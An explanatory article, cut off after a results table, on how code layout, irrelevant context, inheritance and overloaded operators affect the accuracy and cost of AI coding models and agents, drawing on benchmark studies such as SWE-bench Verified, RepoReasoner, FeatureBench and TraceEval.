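# How code organisation and irrelevant context affect the reliability of AI coding

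## What does a model see when it writes or changes code?

AI coding tools run on large language models, which produce text piece by piece, each piece continuing the text before it. When a model writes or changes code, it draws on its parameters, the internal numbers adjusted during training, and on the text supplied with the request. A model can learn the rules of Python or the usual way to sort a list from training, but it can't learn a company's private billing code or the change a colleague made to a public project this morning that way. That information has to be supplied as text, and a person or a program has to choose which text to include.

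Two features of that text affect how often the resulting code is correct and what it costs. One is code organisation, the way programmers divide a program's logic among functions, classes, files and modules. A program can behave identically whether its logic is in one long file or spread over thirty. The other is context noise, text that the model receives but does not need for the task. The two are connected because the layout of the code largely determines how much a model has to read before it reaches the code it needs.

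### Tokens and the context window

Models read and write text as tokens, short runs of characters that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a long function name may take several. Google's developer guide *Long context* equates one million tokens with 50,000 lines of code at 80 characters a line, or about four characters per token.

The context window is the text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account when it produces its next output. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The window holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, every earlier message, the contents of any files that tools have returned, and the model's own answer. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million tokens for the Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus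 5.5 models, and puts 200,000 tokens at about 500 pages, so a full window would hold about 2,500 pages.

Many repositories (a repository is the complete folder of a project's files, with the history of changes to them) are bigger still. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built from 12 popular open-source Python projects, whose codebases average 438,000 lines in 3,010 files, excluding tests. At Google's rate, that is nearly 9 million tokens. Most lines of code are shorter than 80 characters, so the true figure is probably lower, but even at 40 characters per line the code would fill a one-million-token window more than four times.

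Even a repository that fits in the context window costs money to load. One of 40,000 lines is at most 800,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so sending it all once costs up to $6.40. A tool that works in several steps sends it again at every step. Caching, where the provider reuses its earlier processing of the same text, lowers the repeat price to $0.20 per million tokens, or up to 16 cents a step here. Anthropic notes that cached text still counts in full toward the window, and warns on the same page that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, an effect called context rot.

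### How one piece of code depends on another

A function is a named piece of code that runs when other code calls it. A class groups data with the functions that work on it. Programmers store code in ordinary text files. A module is a unit of code that other code can use by name. In Python a module is usually one file, though people also use the word for a larger part of a system with a clear boundary.

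An import is a line, normally at the top of a file, that makes code from another module available. Coupling is how much one piece of code depends on the details of another. If renaming a field in one file breaks four others, the coupling is tight. A call chain is the sequence of functions that call one another when a program runs. For example, a login page might call a function that renews the session, which calls one that issues a new credential, which calls one that writes to a database. A mistake in the database function may show up only on the login page.

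When a file imports a function called `rotate`, a model reading that file sees the function's name but not its code. What `rotate` does, and in what order, is defined in another file, which may not be in the model's context window. Inheritance, by which a class takes over behaviour from another class, and operator overloading, which gives a symbol such as + a new meaning for a particular type, make it even harder to tell which code a given line will run.

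### One bug fix, step by step

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools for searching, reading, editing and running code. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and manages the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a request for a tool call, such as "list the files in this folder", or a final answer to the user, which ends the loop. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle in Claude Code as gathering context, acting and verifying.

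Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates how context builds up during a Claude Code session. In the example, a user reports that people get a 401 error (the web's code for a request without valid login details) after a token refresh. "Token" here means a login credential, not a unit of text. The counts below are illustrative, and the running totals are the sums of those counts.

| Step | What enters the window | Tokens added | Running total |
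|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Standing instructions, project notes, names of tools and skills | 7,850 | 7,850 |
| Read the request | One sentence from the user | 45 | 7,895 |
| Open the main login file | Full text of `auth.ts` | 2,400 | 10,295 |
| Follow an import | Full text of `tokens.ts`, plus a short rule file that the harness attaches | 1,480 | 11,775 |
| Trace the login flow further | Full text of `middleware.ts` | 1,800 | 13,575 |
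| Check the existing tests | Full text of `auth.test.ts`, plus another rule file | 1,890 | 15,465 |
| Search for "refreshToken" | Search results from across the codebase | 600 | 16,065 |
| Reason about the cause | An explanation: the old credential becomes invalid too early | 800 | 16,865 |
| Edit the login file | The change, plus a note from an automatic formatter | 520 | 17,385 |
| Add a test for the bug | The new test, plus the formatter's note | 700 | 18,085 |
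| Run the tests | Test output | 1,200 | 19,285 |
| Report back | A short summary | 400 | 19,685 |

The user's sentence makes up about 0.2% of the final window. The four files take up 6,900 tokens, more than a third, and the two edits total 1,000. The agent opened `tokens.ts` and `middleware.ts`, which total 2,900 tokens, but changed neither. It is hard to tell from the log alone whether those files were context noise. The agent may well have needed `tokens.ts` to understand the order of events, and `middleware.ts` could have been irrelevant. This is why the signal ratio, the share of the context that a task needs, is often hard to measure.

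The token footprint of a task, meaning all the tokens an agent reads and writes while doing it, can be many times larger than what the window holds at any moment. Each call to the model includes everything before it, so a file that the agent opened by mistake early on is normally still there at the end. Suppose the session above takes nine calls, the shortest with about 7,900 input tokens and the longest with about 19,300. The model then processes roughly 130,000 input tokens, although the transcript stays under 20,000. Providers charge the most for output tokens, because the model generates them one at a time, less for fresh input, and the least for input from the cache (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*).

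Caching works only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. That's why, as Bolin explains, Codex adds new material at the end and avoids rewriting what came before. When the context window is nearly full, the harness compacts the conversation into a shorter version. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed early instructions. After compaction, the agent has to reopen a file if it needs the exact text again.

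### The same fix in a single shot

In a single-shot setting, the model gets one fixed prompt and can't look anything up or run code. In the baseline experiments of Jimenez and colleagues, that prompt contained instructions, the bug report, a selection of files and an example of the output format. The model had to answer with a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. A keyword-based ranking formula selected the files, up to a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens. Selecting code from a repository to put in the model's context window is called retrieval, and here it happened once, before the model began its answer.

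If the login bug goes through this procedure with only `auth.ts` in the prompt, the model has to guess what the functions in `tokens.ts` do. It may write a plausible call to a function that doesn't exist, and it won't get an error message to correct it. An agent can open `tokens.ts`, which uses 1,100 tokens in the example, or run the tests to check its guess.

Results from single-shot models and from agents therefore have to be read separately. If a team splits one file into five, a single-shot model that receives only one of the five may fail more often. An agent may fix the bug just as often but take more steps, so its token use rises while its pass rate barely changes. (Pass rate here means the share of tasks, or of a task's hidden tests, that the model's code passes; studies differ on which they count.) The source of irrelevant text also differs, because researchers choose the text and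 its amount in a single-shot experiment, whereas an agent collects its own by opening the wrong files. In discussing a single-shot study of code editing, *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) points out that an agent with several turns can make up for missing context by reading more, so conclusions about agents need experiments that let the agent take those turns.

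Some set-ups fall in between. Some code assistants work only from the file open in the editor, and Sam-Bodden's set-up allowed up to two more attempts when an edit failed to apply, but no test runs. When reading any study, it helps to check whether the model could fetch missing code and whether it could find out that its answer was wrong.

### Three ways to fail

A model can write a wrong fix because it never saw the code it needed, because that code was mixed in with a lot of other material, or because it saw the code but misunderstood it.

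Missing code is partly a problem of localisation, which means finding the files and functions a task requires changing. But the model usually needs to see more code than it has to change. The repair to `auth.ts` may depend on what a function in `tokens.ts` does, even though `tokens.ts` doesn't change. When code is buried, everything relevant is in the context window along with 50 other files, and the model edits a similar-looking function in the wrong file. When code is misread, the model has the right two files and little else, but still gets the order of events wrong.

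An agent's log lists the files it opened, so missing code is fairly easy to spot afterwards. Telling buried code from misread code requires removing the surrounding text and rerunning the task several times, since the same prompt can produce different answers. If the fixes are now correct, the surrounding text was the problem. The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Retrieving more files makes it less likely that something is missing but more likely that the important part gets buried. If the model misreads the code in front of it, changing the amount of text won't help much, and clearer code, a stronger model or a test run has a better chance of helping.

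### How SWE-bench Verified scores a fix

To compare any of this, researchers need a way to decide whether a fix is correct. Many, including Sam-Bodden and Bai and colleagues, use SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of Jimenez and colleagues' SWE-bench. Each task starts from a real issue, usually a bug report or feature request, that human developers have since resolved. The model gets the issue text and the codebase from before the fix. In the original benchmark, the average issue is 195 words long, and the average human solution (the "gold patch") changes about 33 lines across 1.7 files.

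OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each fix is scored with tests the model never sees. Tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with an expected one. Some of them fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether the model has solved the problem. The others pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the model has broken anything else. The model's fix counts only if it passes every test in both sets. In one task, a function called `kernS` in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the hidden test checks that it returns the right expression. The score doesn't measure whether the new code is readable or well organised.

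The word "Verified" refers to a screening in which 93 software developers helped OpenAI review 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and select 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the screening missed problems. In an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The company also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the human fixes or task details from memory. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench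 Pro's tasks are broken too.

Broken tests distort results less when a study runs the same model on the same tasks and changes only the context, because the same flaws affect both sides of the comparison. Memorisation is a bigger problem because a model that has memorised the fix doesn't need to see the code, so missing or noisy context could look less harmful than it would be on a private codebase.

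Researchers can also look up which files the gold patch changed and put exactly those files in the prompt. This is called oracle context, and it rules out failed retrieval as the reason a model gets a task wrong. Sam-Bodden gives every condition the same oracle files and varies only how the code is presented, which separates finding the place to edit from acting on it. Working developers have no such oracle, so these scores are best read as a ceiling on what better retrieval could achieve. The ceiling is imperfect because, as Jimenez and colleagues point out, the edited files alone may lack code that the model needs to predict how the program will behave. In Sam-Bodden's study, the shortened versions of the files also reveal where the edit belongs, which the full files don't.

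## Why is logic spread across files harder for a model to follow?

To follow a call chain, a model has to work out what each function returns and changes. If `auth.ts` calls `rotate`, and `rotate` calls a function that writes to the database, the model needs to know what both functions do to understand what happens in `auth.ts`. If it wrongly assumes that `rotate` saves the new credential before cancelling the old one, it will probably get later steps wrong too.

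Links like these also occur within a single file. When they cross files, the linked code may be missing from the context window. The model also has to match a name to a file through an import line, which may rename the function or point to a file that only re-exports it from a third.

Questions about real projects often span several files. *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 720 questions about 15 Python repositories, written from templates based on questions developers had asked on GitHub. Answering one involves an average of 8.71 functions in 3.19 files, and 77.6% of the questions need knowledge from more than one file. The researchers wanted demanding questions, so the share that need multiple files may well be lower in everyday work.

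### How small errors add up

If a model gets each link right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it gets a chain of *n* links right with probability 0.95 to the power *n*. That is 77% for 5 links, 60% for 10 and 36% for 20. With a probability of 0.99 per link, it would get a chain of 10 right 90% of the time, so a small improvement on each link makes a long chain much more likely to be right.

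Real chains break both assumptions. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands one convention in a codebase will misread every function that uses it. This makes long chains more reliable than the formula predicts. If all the links always succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would be 95% at any length. Unequal links lower the chance of success, even when the average stays the same. If nine links each have a 99% chance of success and one has a 59% chance, the average is still 95%, but the chance that all ten succeed is 54% instead of 60%. A hard link can be a call that uses dynamic dispatch, where the object's type at run time determines which version of a method runs.

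A mistake at one link also doesn't always make the answer wrong. The mistake may concern a value that the program never uses, or the model may guess the result from a function's name without following the chain. An agent can also run the code and correct itself. So the calculation gives a reason to expect trouble with long chains, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

### Predicting what a test returns

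In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on call chains from real programs. They ran the test suites of 100 Python repositories from more than 20 scientific fields, while a plugin for the testing tool pytest recorded every function call in order, with the files it came from and went to. These records give the path the program actually took, which import lines alone can't show. Only 15 repositories passed all their tests and produced usable traces. The benchmark, published in July 2026, draws on 14 of them and has 858 questions about outputs and 169 about call chains.

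The researchers made the output questions from the tests' assertions, which are lines that compare a result with an expected value. They hid the expected value and had the model fill it in. One test, from the climate-modelling library climlab, sets up a surface with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes and checks that the shape of the temperature field is (90, 180, 1). The 90 and 180 appear in the test, but the 1 comes from code further down the chain, in other files.

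Seven models answered in a single shot. With oracle context, the prompt held up to 10,000 tokens from exactly the files in the recorded trace. For comparison, a keyword ranking formula chose the files, up to 10,000 or 30,000 tokens. The table gives the share of first answers that were right.

| Model | Oracle files | Retrieved, 10,000 tokens | Retrieved, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
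| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (reasoning mode off) | 62.4% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 34.1% | 36.7% |

Switching from oracle files to 10,000 tokens of retrieved files lowered every model's score by 8.5 to 14.8 points. Tripling the retrieved text then raised four models' scores and lowered three, none by more than 4.3 points. The benefit of the extra relevant code and the harm from the extra noise roughly cancelled out.

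The oracle column, where the model is given the right files, is more relevant to tracing. DeepSeek-R1 got 41.5% of the answers wrong with 10,000 tokens of retrieved files and 30.9% wrong with the oracle files, so about three quarters of its failures would remain even if retrieval were perfect.

Some of those failures have nothing to do with following code, because the scoring required an exact match. Wrong values made up between 50% and 83% of the errors, depending on the model. The rest were answers in the wrong format, or variable names where the test needed a value. For Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting alone accounted for 35.3% of the errors. In one wrong-value case, a model answered with a variable that the program defines only after the line in question.

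Memorisation could instead have raised the scores, since these repositories are public. To check, the researchers had a GPT-4 tool change the input values in the tests and recompute the expected results. Every model did worse on the new version, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 69.1% to 65.0% and GPT-4.1-Mini from 66.6% to 58.8%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of memorisation, which is plausible, but the tool was also designed to produce more complex test cases, so some of the drop may come from harder questions.

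### Listing the files that run

In the second task, the model received a test and a pool of source files totalling 20,000 tokens, and had to list the files that run when the test does. The researchers mixed files from the real call chain with random files from the same repository to set the signal ratio at 25%, 50% or 100% (the oracle setting). They scored the lists on precision, the share of listed files that ran, and recall, the share of files that ran that the model listed. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

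| Model | F1 at 25% signal | F1 at 50% signal | F1 with oracle files | Oracle precision | Oracle recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 46.5% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.1% | 45.7% | 54.3% | 91.3% | 38.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41.7% | 37.7% | 52.6% | 90.8% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8% | 44.7% | 52.0% | 95.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 38.8% | 39.7% | 51.1% | 91.2% | 35.5% |
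| Qwen-2.5-14B | 16.7% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 41.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 15.8% | 17.8% | 23.5% | 29.5% | 19.6% |

Nearly all the files DeepSeek-R1 listed were correct, but it missed almost two thirds of the files that ran. Even Gemini-2.5-Flash, the best model tested, gave a fully correct answer only 21.3% of the time with oracle files. The two weakest models often gave answers the researchers couldn't parse, so their scores are poor evidence of how well they trace code.

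Irrelevant files don't seem to be the reason models miss relevant ones. When DeepSeek-R1 went from 50% signal to only the oracle files, its precision rose from 82.1% to 95.2%, but its recall slipped from 37.3% to 35.7%. Removing the irrelevant files led it to list fewer wrong files but didn't help it find more of the right ones. After reading 100 failed answers, Wang and colleagues concluded that models find the files a test imports directly and lose track of those further down the import chain. Errors that compound from one import to the next would produce the same pattern.

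Part of the low recall may come from the experiment itself, though, because a model can hardly list files that it never saw. The paper describes the pool in one place as containing every file in the call chain, and in another as containing only some of them. A fixed limit of 20,000 tokens would leave out files from the chain whenever it is long, especially at 25% signal, where those files get only about a quarter of the space.

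### Do deeper chains make it worse?

If errors compound, accuracy should fall as call chains get longer. *LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting a repository's code into one long prompt and asking multiple-choice questions about which functions lead to which. Three open-weight models answered 100 questions at each of three call depths.

| Model | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
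|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 30% | 28% | 20% |
| GLM-4-9b-chat | 23% | 22% | 23% |

He and colleagues describe this as a consistent decline, but I am cautious about that reading. The paper's sample question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and GLM-4 scores close to that at every depth. With 100 questions per cell, chance alone can easily move a score by four or five points, and the drops of 8 and 10 points in the other two models aren't far outside that range.

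Accuracy at depth 2 is also too low to test whether errors compound across links. In the sample question, A calling B calling C counts as depth 3, so depth 2 is a single direct call. A model that resolved 95% of links should do very well there, but the best of these scored 31%. Larger models did better on the benchmark's main set of call-graph questions, where prompts averaged more than 200,000 tokens: o3-mini scored 42.3%, DeepSeek-R1 41.0% and GPT-4.1 33.2%. But DeepSeek-R1 had a window of only 64,000 tokens, and the researchers cut the middle out of longer prompts, so it often answered without seeing most of the code.

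*CodeFlowBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle dependencies when writing code. It split solutions to programming problems into functions and had the model write one per turn, starting with the functions that later ones would reuse. On 1,000 recent problems from the competition site Codeforces, Gemini 3 Flash solved 65.5% when it wrote all the functions at once and 48.4% when it wrote them turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47.9% to 31.6%, and GPT-5 from 37.6% to 26.5%. In the turn-by-turn version, the model commits to each function before it has written the code that will use it.

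The models solved far fewer problems when the dependencies between functions branched. The branching score is the number of functions in a solution divided by the depth of its longest chain, so a straight line of calls scores 1 and a branching structure scores more. Gemini 3 Flash solved 54% of the straight-line problems and 5% of those in the most branched group. GPT-5 solved 30% and 0%.

The effect of depth alone was less clear. Before its first failure, GPT-5 completed an average of 0.87 levels in two-level chains, 1.31 in three-level chains and 1.54 in four-level chains, or 43%, 44% and 39% of the levels. Harder problems also tend to have more functions. Problems with more than seven have an average Codeforces difficulty rating approaching 2,900, among the hardest on the site. A low score on a branched problem may therefore reflect difficult mathematics as much as difficult structure.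 These competition solutions are also single programs, so the result concerns links between functions, not between files.

### Missing names in real feature work

In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on building whole features. They used test runs to trace which functions a feature depends on in 24 Python repositories, removed those functions, and asked agents to restore the feature. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed 11.0% of the 200 tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex in Codex completed 12.5%. Opus 4.5 scores 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

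The researchers found that Opus 4.5's most common failure was a NameError, which Python raises when code uses an undefined name. Typically, the agent had edited one file and left out an import or definition that the edit relied on. Another group of failures, TypeErrors and AttributeErrors, occurred because the agent guessed the arguments or attributes of components in other files without opening those files. Among the remaining failures, the largest group was code that ran but returned the wrong value.

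Unlike the models in RepoReasoner, these agents could open any file and run any code. Python raises a NameError only when it executes the faulty line, so many of these mistakes probably remained because the agent never executed that line or ran out of steps before fixing it.

Changes that have to agree across files can fail less noticeably. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) studies repairs that need several separate edits. One of its bugs needed seven edits in three files, and no agent changed all three files. Claude Code and Codex each changed two. Claude Code fixed all 12 failing tests and Codex fixed 10, but each broke two other tests. The edited files now stored certain keys in a new form, while the third file still expected the old one. No missing name would have alerted the agents to this dependency.

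Zhou and colleagues also tested, on 30 of the tasks, how much it matters that the prompt describes the interfaces, meaning the names, inputs and outputs of the functions to build. Without these descriptions, the share of tasks solved fell from 10.0% to 3.3% for Gemini 3 Pro (two tasks) and from 20.0% to 16.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex (one task). Showing the agents the hidden tests had a much bigger effect, raising the two models to 60.0% and 63.3%. Tests show exactly how other code will call the new feature and what it should return, and they let the agent find its own mistakes.

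The low scores can't be attributed to file boundaries alone. An average FeatureBench solution has 790 lines in 15.7 files and has to pass far more tests than a SWE-bench solution, which averages 33 lines in 1.7 files. Opus 4.5's pass rate also fell as the required code got longer. Scores were no better on tasks where the agent built the feature from scratch, with no existing codebase to trace. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed 8.8% of those, compared with 11.4% of the tasks set in an existing repository.

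### Is the file boundary itself to blame?

Tasks that involve more files usually involve more code and more reasoning too. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), agents had to write a test that reproduces a reported bug. In most programming languages, they succeeded less often when the human fix touched several files, but such fixes are usually longer, and length alone can matter a lot. In *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), which covers mobile apps, models that were given the files needing changes resolved between 10.7% and 30.4% of the tasks whose fix was at most 10 lines long, and none whose fix was longer than 500 lines.

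Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, tried to separate these factors statistically. They took 45,769 tasks that Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted, an average of about five times each, and trained a predictor on fixed properties of the tasks. Given one solved and one unsolved task, it ranked the solved one as easier about 86% of the time. The predictor relied most on how fragmented the human fix was and how large the repository was. Fragmentation means the number and spacing of separate edits, which can all be in one file. The researchers measured the number of files separately, but had to drop the total count from the predictor because it overlapped too much with their other measures. The result is a correlation from one model, and it is stronger evidence about scattered edits than about file boundaries.

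Controlled experiments have so far varied properties other than how logic is spread across files. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, vary the number of functions, steps and instructions in a synthetic program, one at a time. *In Line with Context* (2026) describes a method that comes closer, which places the function to be written inside the code that calls it. This removes the distance between the two, but it also changes which code the model sees.

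None of these studies runs a clean test, which would move one program's functions between files without changing what they do and give the model the same task each time. RepoReasoner comes closest because its oracle condition removes retrieval as a factor, but it has no matching questions with the same logic in one file. The models tested are also at least a generation old. Anthropic, for example, has since moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

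I suspect such a test would find that the file boundary itself does little harm when every file is already in the prompt. The boundary then adds only a file path and an import line, and the model has to follow the same calls either way. The greater harm probably comes from files that are missing from the prompt or that an agent never opens.

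## Why do inheritance and overloaded operators mislead models?

An ordinary function call uses the same name as the function's definition, so a model that sees `rotate(token)` can look for a function called `rotate`. Inheritance makes the name a less reliable guide because several classes can each have a method with the same name. With operator overloading, the names don't match at all, because the calling code contains a symbol instead of the method's name.

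The small program below does both. It has four files, and all amounts are in cents.

```python
# money.py
class Money:
    def __init__(self, cents):
        self.cents = cents

    def __add__(self, other):
        total = self.cents + other.cents
        return Money(round(total / 5) * 5)

# accounts.py
class Account:
    def __init__(self, balance):
        self.balance = balance

    def close(self):
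        return self.balance

# savings.py
from accounts import Account
from money import Money

class SavingsAccount(Account):
    def close(self):
        return self.balance + Money(250)

# billing.py
def settle(account, refund):
    return account.close() + refund
```

Closing an account pays out its balance. A savings account overrides `close`, replacing the version it would inherit from `Account`, and adds a bonus of 250 cents. `Money` redefines `+` so that every sum rounds to the nearest 5 cents, as cash totals do in some countries without one-cent coins.

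Suppose another file calls `settle(SavingsAccount(Money(1002)), Money(101))`. Python then does the following:

1. It creates the account. `SavingsAccount` has no `__init__` method of its own, so Python uses the one in `Account`.
2. It reaches `account.close()`. Python looks in the object's own class before it looks in the parent class, so the version in `savings.py` runs.
3. That version computes `self.balance + Money(250)`. The object on the left is a `Money`, so Python calls `Money.__add__`. The sum is 1252, which rounds to 1250.
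4. Back in `settle`, Python adds the refund by calling `Money.__add__` again, and 1351 rounds to 1350.

A model that gets one or both of these features wrong arrives at a different amount.

| Version of `close` the model assumes | Meaning of `+` the model assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `Account` | Ordinary addition | 1103 |
| `Account` | Rounds to 5 cents | 1105 |
| `SavingsAccount` | Ordinary addition | 1353 |
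| `SavingsAccount` | Rounds to 5 cents | 1350 (correct) |

All four results look reasonable. If a model edits `settle` based on a wrong one, the program will probably still run without an error message but pay out the wrong amount.

### What a text search finds

Nothing in `billing.py` leads to the relevant code, and the file has no import lines. A search for `close` returns both definitions, but in a real project it would also return every method that closes a file or network connection, plus any comment containing the word. A search for `+` returns every sum in the project. Searching for `__add__` would work, but that word isn't in `billing.py`, so the model would already have to suspect that someone had redefined the operator.

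*Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) measured how much shared names matter when Claude agents list every place that calls a function. For one test, Xu picked functions from the web framework Hono whose names also appear in comments, tests and other code. With text search alone, precision was 7% for `parseAccept`, 18% for `html` and 25% for `stream`, but 100% for `decodeBase64`, which has a more distinctive name. The study is small and these functions aren't overrides, but an overridden method such as `close` would cause the same kind of collision.

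When a type's definition is missing, a model may invent one. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026), which presents a test-generation system, describes a method whose input type was defined in another file. The model could only guess the object's structure from the conditions in the code, and it made up the input `context.eof = true`.

Putting all four files in the prompt would solve this retrieval problem. Even with `money.py` in the prompt, though, a model may still treat `+` as plain addition, because its training data contains an enormous number of programs in which `+` adds two numbers and very few in which it also rounds to 5 cents.

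### Working out which method ran

*An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) introduces TraceEval, which tests whether models can tell which functions a program calls when all the code is in the prompt. Li and colleagues ran the programs to find the calls, whereas earlier benchmarks of call graphs (maps of which function calls which) mostly relied on hand labelling or on tools that analyse code without running it.

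The researchers took source files from 1,655 public GitHub repositories and had GPT-5.4 make each one runnable on its own by adding simple stand-ins for outside libraries and a short driver that calls the file's functions. A tracer then recorded each call as the program ran, using the interpreter's built-in hook for Python and code inserted into each function for JavaScript and Java. They kept only programs that ran without errors, made at least two calls between functions and produced the same calls on three separate runs. That left 10,583 programs, of which they used 2,129 for testing. The programs are short, averaging about 41 lines in Python and 62 in Java, with around three recorded calls each.

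Each model listed in a single shot what each function calls when the program runs. Each had explicit instructions to account for inheritance. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | F1, Python | F1, JavaScript | F1, Java | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 81.9% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.3% | 50.0% | 72.2% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 64.5% |
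| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63.1% | 54.0% | 69.3% | 54.8% | 71.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 53.8% | 59.5% | 48.7% | 78.4% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.3% | 45.7% | 33.9% | 35.5% | 58.8% | 44.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 49.5% | 32.3% | 13.7% | 53.5% | 23.1% | 31.8% |

Apart from Gemini, these models found most of the real calls but also listed many that never happened. In RepoReasoner, the models listed few wrong files but missed most of the right ones. Call chains there ran through many files, while everything here fits on a page or two.

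Li and colleagues then read a sample of the false calls from Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model. In one, from the Java program Apktool, the method `ExtFile.close()` calls `close()` on a field declared as a `Directory`. `Directory` is an interface, which in Java is a type that normally lists methods without giving their code. The classes `FileDirectory`, for folders, and `ZipRODirectory`, for archive files, supply the code. The test input wasn't a folder, so `ZipRODirectory.close` ran, but Opus 4.6 answered `Directory.close`, the method of the declared type. This is the same mistake as assuming that `settle` runs the `close` in `Account`. A failure to retrieve the right code can't explain it, because the prompt contained the whole program.

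The audit also found two kinds of error unrelated to inheritance. Opus 4.6 sometimes listed a call from a branch that the test input never reached. It also sometimes named a class when the program created an object, but the tracer records object creation differently or not at all. Li and colleagues give no counts for the three kinds of error, so the share due to inheritance is unknown.

Some of the low scores probably come from the benchmark's answer conventions. After fine-tuning (extra training) on 8,454 other TraceEval programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B rose from 9.5% to 65.1%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6 without such training. A model this small more likely learned what the tracer counts as a call than how to understand programs better than Sonnet 4.6 does. The programs may also be less realistic than they look. Li and colleagues describe the original function bodies as intact, but their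 prompt asked GPT-5.4 to keep each program to 15–40 lines and simplify if necessary.

*CoCoNUT* (Beger and Dutta, 2025) used an even stricter task, in which models had to list the line numbers a program executes, in order. On 40 object-oriented programs that use features such as inheritance, each in a single file of at most 200 lines, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 20% of the traces exactly right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 1%. On short standalone functions, they got 65.7% and 58.7%. The gap may partly reflect length, because the object-oriented programs were longer, and even on the standalone functions all models usually failed once a trace passed 40 lines. On programs built on recursion (functions that call themselves), no model scored above 3%.

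How much this matters for writing code is also unclear. Beger and Dutta found almost no correlation between the problems that Llama 3.1 70B failed to solve and the ones it failed to trace. In *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, Su and McMillan (2025) trained two open models on tasks such as generating call graphs, and the models got no better at writing, summarising or translating code. Both studies used models that are now old.

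### When plus means minus

The clearest test of prior expectation comes from Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They wrote programs in a small language based on C and put a full set of formal rules in the prompt, defining exactly what each operator does. The model had to predict the final value of every variable. There were three versions of the rules:

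- In the standard version, each symbol has its usual meaning.
- In the swapped version, familiar symbols trade meanings. `+` subtracts and `-` adds, `*` divides and `/` multiplies, `<` means greater than, and `==` means not equal.
- In the unfamiliar version, the operations are the usual ones, but their symbols come from the Caucasian Albanian script, which almost never appears in training data.

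The main set had 162 programs adapted by hand from coding problems, with a median length of 19 lines and random strings for variable names. Before the main test, the researchers checked whether models could read the notation by having them match rules to plain-English descriptions. Most models scored close to 100%, including on the swapped rules, so trouble reading the rules doesn't explain the results below.

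| Model | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped symbols | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason step by step | 68% | 78% | 2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 84% | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100% | 97% | 94% |

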